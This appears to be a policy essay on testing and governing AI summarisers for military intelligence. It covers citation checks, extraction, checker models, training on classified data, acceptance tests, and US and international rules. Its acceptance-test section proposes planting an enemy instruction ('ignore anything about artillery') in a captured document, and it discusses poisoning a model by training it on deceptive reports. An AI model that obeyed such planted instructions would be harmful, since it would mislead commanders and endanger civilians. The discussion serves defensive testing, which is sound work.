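Adopters reply that an analyst may be ten hours into a shift with 200 reports still to read. A model does not get tired, so a trained analyst who has one may miss less than a tired analyst who has none, even if she sometimes trusts it too much. As medical evidence for this, BrainFacts describes a study in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent with AI, although automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes. In the studies of medical notes, AI was less likely than clinicians to leave information out but more likely to invent it. An intelligence staff might accept that trade-off for reports nobody would otherwise read, but not for a paragraph that could lead to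 an artillery strike.

A randomised trial could settle much of this argument. Researchers would give the same reports, with known answers, to analysts alone, to analysts with a model and to the model alone, then count the important facts each group missed and the false claims each passed on. No such trial with intelligence analysts seems to be public. The West Point and Israeli experiments instead compared advice from an AI with advice from a person.

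*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes such a trial in medicine. Researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians therefore got little benefit from a strong model on these cases, perhaps because they rejected its good answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors also receive training in AI.

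Someone had already selected and written up the facts of those medical cases. A trial for intelligence staffs would need more reports than the unaided analysts could finish reading, because the model's main advantage is that it can read what they can't get to. The reports would also have to include some planted by an enemy, and at least one doubt that is mentioned only once.

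## Tests, rules and technical safeguards

Developers can build some checks into the software, so that less depends on whether a tired reviewer opens the file. Each check stops only some kinds of error, so a headquarters also has to test the whole system, and rules can require it to.

### Links, copied sentences and refusals

The most familiar safeguard is a link from each claim to its source. According to *Perilous Surrender*, in the opinion newsletter Savage Minds, the version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website has a search function that supplies detailed citations. But a reader given a link to a twelve-page debriefing still has to find the right line. A stricter design makes the model return the exact words it relied on, and ordinary software then checks that those words appear in the report. This catches every invented quotation, however bad the model is, but the software can't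 judge whether a quotation supports the claim. If a report contained the sentence "The bread reaches the mill before dawn", that quotation would pass the check whether it was cited for a claim about shells, food or a different mill.

Extraction is a stronger safeguard because the model only chooses which sentences matter, and ordinary software copies them unchanged. The model therefore cannot turn grid 374 512 into 347 512 or drop "possibly" from the middle of a sentence. The design guarantees this without a test, but only for the text that the software copies. If that text is a machine translation of a radio call, the software also copies any mistakes in the translation.

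Extraction can still lose context. Suppose an interrogation report reads "His battery has almost run out of shells. The interrogator did not believe him." If the model picks only the first sentence, the commander gets the prisoner's claim without the warning. Copying the source, time, grade and any linguist's note along with each sentence would prevent most such cases. Extracted summaries are also choppy and leave contradictions unresolved, which is tolerable for five reports about a mill but not for a week of reporting on a whole front.

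Developers can also make the system decline to answer when it has too little evidence. For example, the software can call the model only if the search finds a close enough match. The double-answer check that Kalai and his co-authors tried is another option, though it discarded right answers as well as wrong ones. But in intelligence work, the most important report may be the only one of its kind. A rule requiring two independent sources would suppress the intercept about the bread. It would be safer to withhold the conclusion and show the evidence, which is that one intercept mentions a delivery to the mill and no other report establishes what was in it.

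### A second model as checker

A second model can split a summary into single claims and judge whether the reports support each one. In the example of the headquarters that reads 20 summaries a day, 10 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. If the checker catches 80 per cent of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the right ones, it produces about 58 alerts. At a minute each, an analyst can review these in about an hour, while checking all 1,000 claims would take her nearly 17 hours. Two of the ten wrong claims would still get through.

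Both rates are invented, and the second model may fail on the same claims that the first got wrong. If neither can interpret Russian military slang, both will misread a report of two wounded men as one of two missile launchers. A checker from a different company helps somewhat, but the experiment in which nine models were worth about two independent votes suggests that it helps less than buyers would hope. Automatic checks of this kind agreed with human raters in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, so they can be used to compare two systems' average performance, but that doesn't show they will catch a particular false sentence before an attack.

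A checker that starts from the summary cannot find what the summary left out. Developers can instead have the second model list the important facts in the reports and check whether each appears in the summary. This would probably catch missing fuel dumps, but it would catch a missing code word only if the second model identified a note about bread as important.

### Labels on machine-written text

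A visible label might have prompted questions about the Chinese ship earlier, since the officials who stopped the boarding discovered only late that a chatbot had helped to write the report. Labels become less useful as more reports carry them. Staff can give an extra check to one labelled report in twenty, but if nineteen in twenty were labelled, the label would no longer help them choose which to check.

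The wording of a label also matters. A reader can act on "No person has read the underlying intercept", but "AI-assisted" is too vague, since it could mean that the model corrected a comma or that it invented a cargo.

There seems to be no public test of whether labels help intelligence staff find errors. The experiments with Israeli soldiers suggest that the source of information affects decisions, but not that it makes people look at the evidence.

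### Training on classified reports

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. An unnamed defence official expects this training to make models more accurate at certain tasks, according to the article's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Companies would train copies of their models in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and first try the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

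A model trained on ten thousand intercepts from one front might well learn that the enemy calls shells "bread", and so not need the linguist's note. It would still need retrieval to get information from last night's call. When the enemy changed the code, the model would keep using the old meaning until someone retrained it.

The main danger of training a model on secrets is that it could reveal them to staff who are not cleared to see them. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that this could happen if the whole Defense Department shares one model. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, which relays his warning, adds that a leak to the public is not the concern, since the models would be for military use only. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, gives the names of military personnel as an example of what staff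 might find out. The access controls used with retrieval don't work on what a model has learned in training.

Training a separate model for each group of users would solve this in principle. But with ten compartments of secret information, officers could have any of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations of access, which is too many to train a model for each. The Pentagon could instead train one model for each broad level of secrecy and use retrieval for the narrower compartments. It will need some such arrangement, because it plans to put commercial models on two tiers of classified network, Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

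Even retrieval protects secrets only if documents are marked correctly. In August the Air Force sought a replacement for its manual classification process, which it blamed for high error rates and frequent overclassification. On 5 October Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered a pilot of AI tools for classifying documents, with a first limited version due within 180 days (ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*). If one of these tools gave the linguist's note too high a marking, the officer who needed it would receive a summary that left it out and described a bread delivery.

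Training also makes it harder to undo an enemy's deception. If a staff discovers that somebody planted the report about the mill, it can delete the report from a store, but it cannot reliably remove what a model learned from the report, as John Beieler warned. Puscas writes that attackers could in theory corrupt a model at any stage of its training, and that researchers know little about which stages are most vulnerable. Most companies worry about attackers planting text on public web pages, whereas an intelligence service would be training its model partly on text that the enemy wrote to deceive it.

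All these accounts of the plan come from the MIT article. In September a senior Pentagon official was still asking Congress for the data centres needed for large-scale training on intercepts, so that training had probably not begun.

### A sound acceptance test

A buyer runs an acceptance test before putting a system into service. For a wartime summariser, the best material is a set of past reports whose outcome is now known. Testers could take the real file on an old river crossing, remove everything dated after the evening before the attack, and ask the system what the enemy was doing. They have to exclude famous operations and any others the model could have read about in training. Cases with known outcomes are also a biased sample, because staffs learn what was in a building mostly when they had reason to look. The test therefore needs some files for which the correct answer is that nobody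 can tell.

The testers then plant problems in the files. They change a date so that two reports conflict, add a reworded copy of an intercept and attribute it to an ally, and insert a false report of the kind a deception staff would write. They put one important doubt in a single sentence near the end. At least one captured document should contain an instruction to the model, such as "ignore anything about artillery". A model receives its user's instructions and its documents as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow an instruction the enemy wrote.

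Before anyone runs a system, experienced officers should write down which facts the commander must have and how much each kind of error matters. If they decided this afterwards, they could favour a system they already liked.

| Error | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: minor detail | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Invented: wrong unit or time | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Invented: command post in an ordinary house | 100 | 0 | 1 |
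| Omitted: minor detail | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Omitted: doubt or contradiction | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Omitted: civilians at the site | 100 | 0 | 2 |

System A makes 39 errors and System B makes 15, so a buyer who only counted errors would choose B. With the weights, A scores 42 for inventions and 60 for omissions, while B scores 122 and 235, which is worse on both. Separate scores are useful because a headquarters might use a system that invents little but omits a lot to sort reports that nobody would otherwise read, but not to brief a commander.

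Rare, disastrous errors need a large test. If a system makes no serious error in $n$ independent summaries, the highest true rate $p$ that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent standard is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A system that produces a hundred summaries without a serious error could still make serious errors in 3 per cent of its summaries. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand, it would need to produce about 3,000 in a row without a serious error. Checking those at 50 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or roughly six weeks' work for ten analysts.

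The staff should repeat at least part of the test whenever the developer changes the model, the prompt or the search settings. Even raising the number of retrieved passages from five to ten could return the linguist's note to the results, or make it easier to miss among reports about rations. The staff should also hide some test files from the supplier and replace a few each time. Otherwise, the system may end up doing well only on the test.

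No public military test of a language model seems to combine these features. One of the closest is a medical pilot whose results the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They recorded over 800 potential weaknesses and biases, but that count cannot be converted into errors per summary. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's 90-day validation process is for image models, and the 2023 exercises took place before their organisers had settled on what to measure.

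Testing after a system enters service looks patchy too. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their project once it was in use (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent all the Pentagon's AI projects. Still, a team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system may not notice if the system gets worse.

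### What American rules require of a summary

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on military AI, hardly affects summaries. As revised in January 2023, it requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A summariser is a decision-support system, not a weapon, so the directive sets no standard for the summaries an officer reads before ordering artillery fire.

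The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles come closer. They call for AI that is traceable, with methods and data sources that people can audit, and reliable, with testing within defined uses throughout the system's life. A summariser without source links, or one that nobody had tested on intelligence reports, would fit these principles badly. A 2021 memo turned them into six tenets, including verification and real-time monitoring. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told reporters that it is a memo and not a department instruction. Four of the ten officials said that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets. KJZZ reported that the Pentagon division that manages education on the tenets had permission in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

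Directives 203 and 206 require the intelligence agencies to word finished products carefully and cite their sources, whether a person or a program drafted the text. The framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, was more specific. It forbade agencies to distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless a warning made that clear to readers. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, and the framework is presumably no longer in force.

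Congress has mostly legislated about process. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and develop a common framework for doing so. That work could eventually produce an acceptance test like the one above, but the act doesn't set a maximum error rate for summaries or require analysts to open the original sources.

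The newest rule is the Pentagon's guidance on contracts for language models, issued on 20 October 2026 and reported in Harper's (2026) *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. It implements an order by President Trump against "woke AI". One of its two principles concerns political bias, and the other, "truth-seeking", calls for models to put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, buyers may ask how a supplier evaluated its model, and contractors have 15 business days to answer a written complaint about an output. A headquarters could use the guidance to ask for test results on realistic reports, but the complaints procedure would be too slow to correct a claim about shelling expected the next morning.

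The Pentagon's guidance may not cover the classified systems that matter most. The White House memo behind it does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. In *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, The Vanguard USA could not establish how the Pentagon's guidance treats them.

### Is there really no single set of guidelines?

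Analysts and officials told CNN, in its story about the Chinese ship, that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and the intelligence agencies use AI (The Indian Express). Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports more narrowly that there is no single set of standards for verifying what these systems produce.

The narrower version of the claim fits the published rules, none of which tells an analyst how to check a chatbot's answer before it becomes an intelligence report, or how many errors would disqualify a system. The broader version is true only in the sense that there are several overlapping sets of rules rather than a single one. Directive 203 governs the intelligence agencies, and it isn't clear that it bound an analyst at a special operations command. Classified or local instructions may fill some of the gaps.

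In a statement to The Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the incident. The official wrote that the department "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", but did not mention any rule, procedure or test.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship and school cases. Their letter also criticised the revocation of the memorandum and called for strong tradecraft standards to ensure that no intelligence product contains AI-generated errors (Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). No system could literally meet that standard, and neither could human staff, who make errors of their own. Requiring a named person to open every source before a report can set off a military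 operation would be less ambitious but much easier to enforce.

### The law of armed conflict, and the allies

The law of armed conflict places duties on people, whatever software they use. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Under the Protocol, if they are in doubt about whether a school or a house is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it is not.

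The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates a military objective.

What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances. An honest mistake, based on the best information a commander could reasonably get, is not automatically a violation. But if the original reports about the mill are two clicks away and the lorries will not arrive for six hours, it would be hard to argue that reading only the summary was everything feasible. If secrecy keeps the commander from opening the intercept, someone with the right clearance can read it for her. The law is also a reason to give omissions more weight than they get in most software tests, because a summary may leave out the people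 who work at the mill, and their presence may make the attack unlawful.

NATO's six principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, include traceability and reliability, much like the American ones. They apply to AI in general and so cover the language models in the alliance's copy of Maven, but they are too broad to settle whether a particular summary is good enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, also covers more than weapons. It makes senior officials responsible for managing the risks of AI in their part of defence, so an analyst with concerns has someone to report them to.

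In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. The resolution isn't binding and contains no rules for AI-generated summaries. The UN's long-running talks in Geneva are about autonomous weapons, so a treaty resulting from them probably wouldn't cover software that informs a human decision.

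### The cost of waiting

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he announced his AI strategy in January, Hindustan Times reported. Adopters have a serious argument for this, which is that analysts miss important reports while a system is being tested. Suppose analysts with keyword searches find 8 of the 20 important reports that reach a headquarters each day, and a triage system would find 19. During a six-week acceptance test, the analysts would miss about 460 important reports that the system would have flagged, some of which might have been warnings of an attack.

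The GAO has also criticised slow procedures. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies so that troops get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The GAO later drew attention to weak monitoring of AI. The two positions are consistent, since outdated rules can slow a test without making it more thorough.

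Much of the delay is avoidable. While a headquarters is still testing a new system's summaries, it can use the system to flag reports that nobody would otherwise open. It can also run the summariser on live reports without showing the results to commanders, and have analysts compare those summaries with their own. Most of the 2,500 hours of checking can happen in peacetime. If war starts before the checking is finished, staff may have to use a partly tested system. They should then not use its summaries in decisions to strike unless someone has read the original reports.

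The Pentagon can set separate rules for a particular use of AI. Its chief information officer signed guidance on AI-assisted software development on 31 August 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It took effect eight days later, though drafting it surely took longer. A rule requiring analysts to open the sources behind a machine-written report would need no more than a page.
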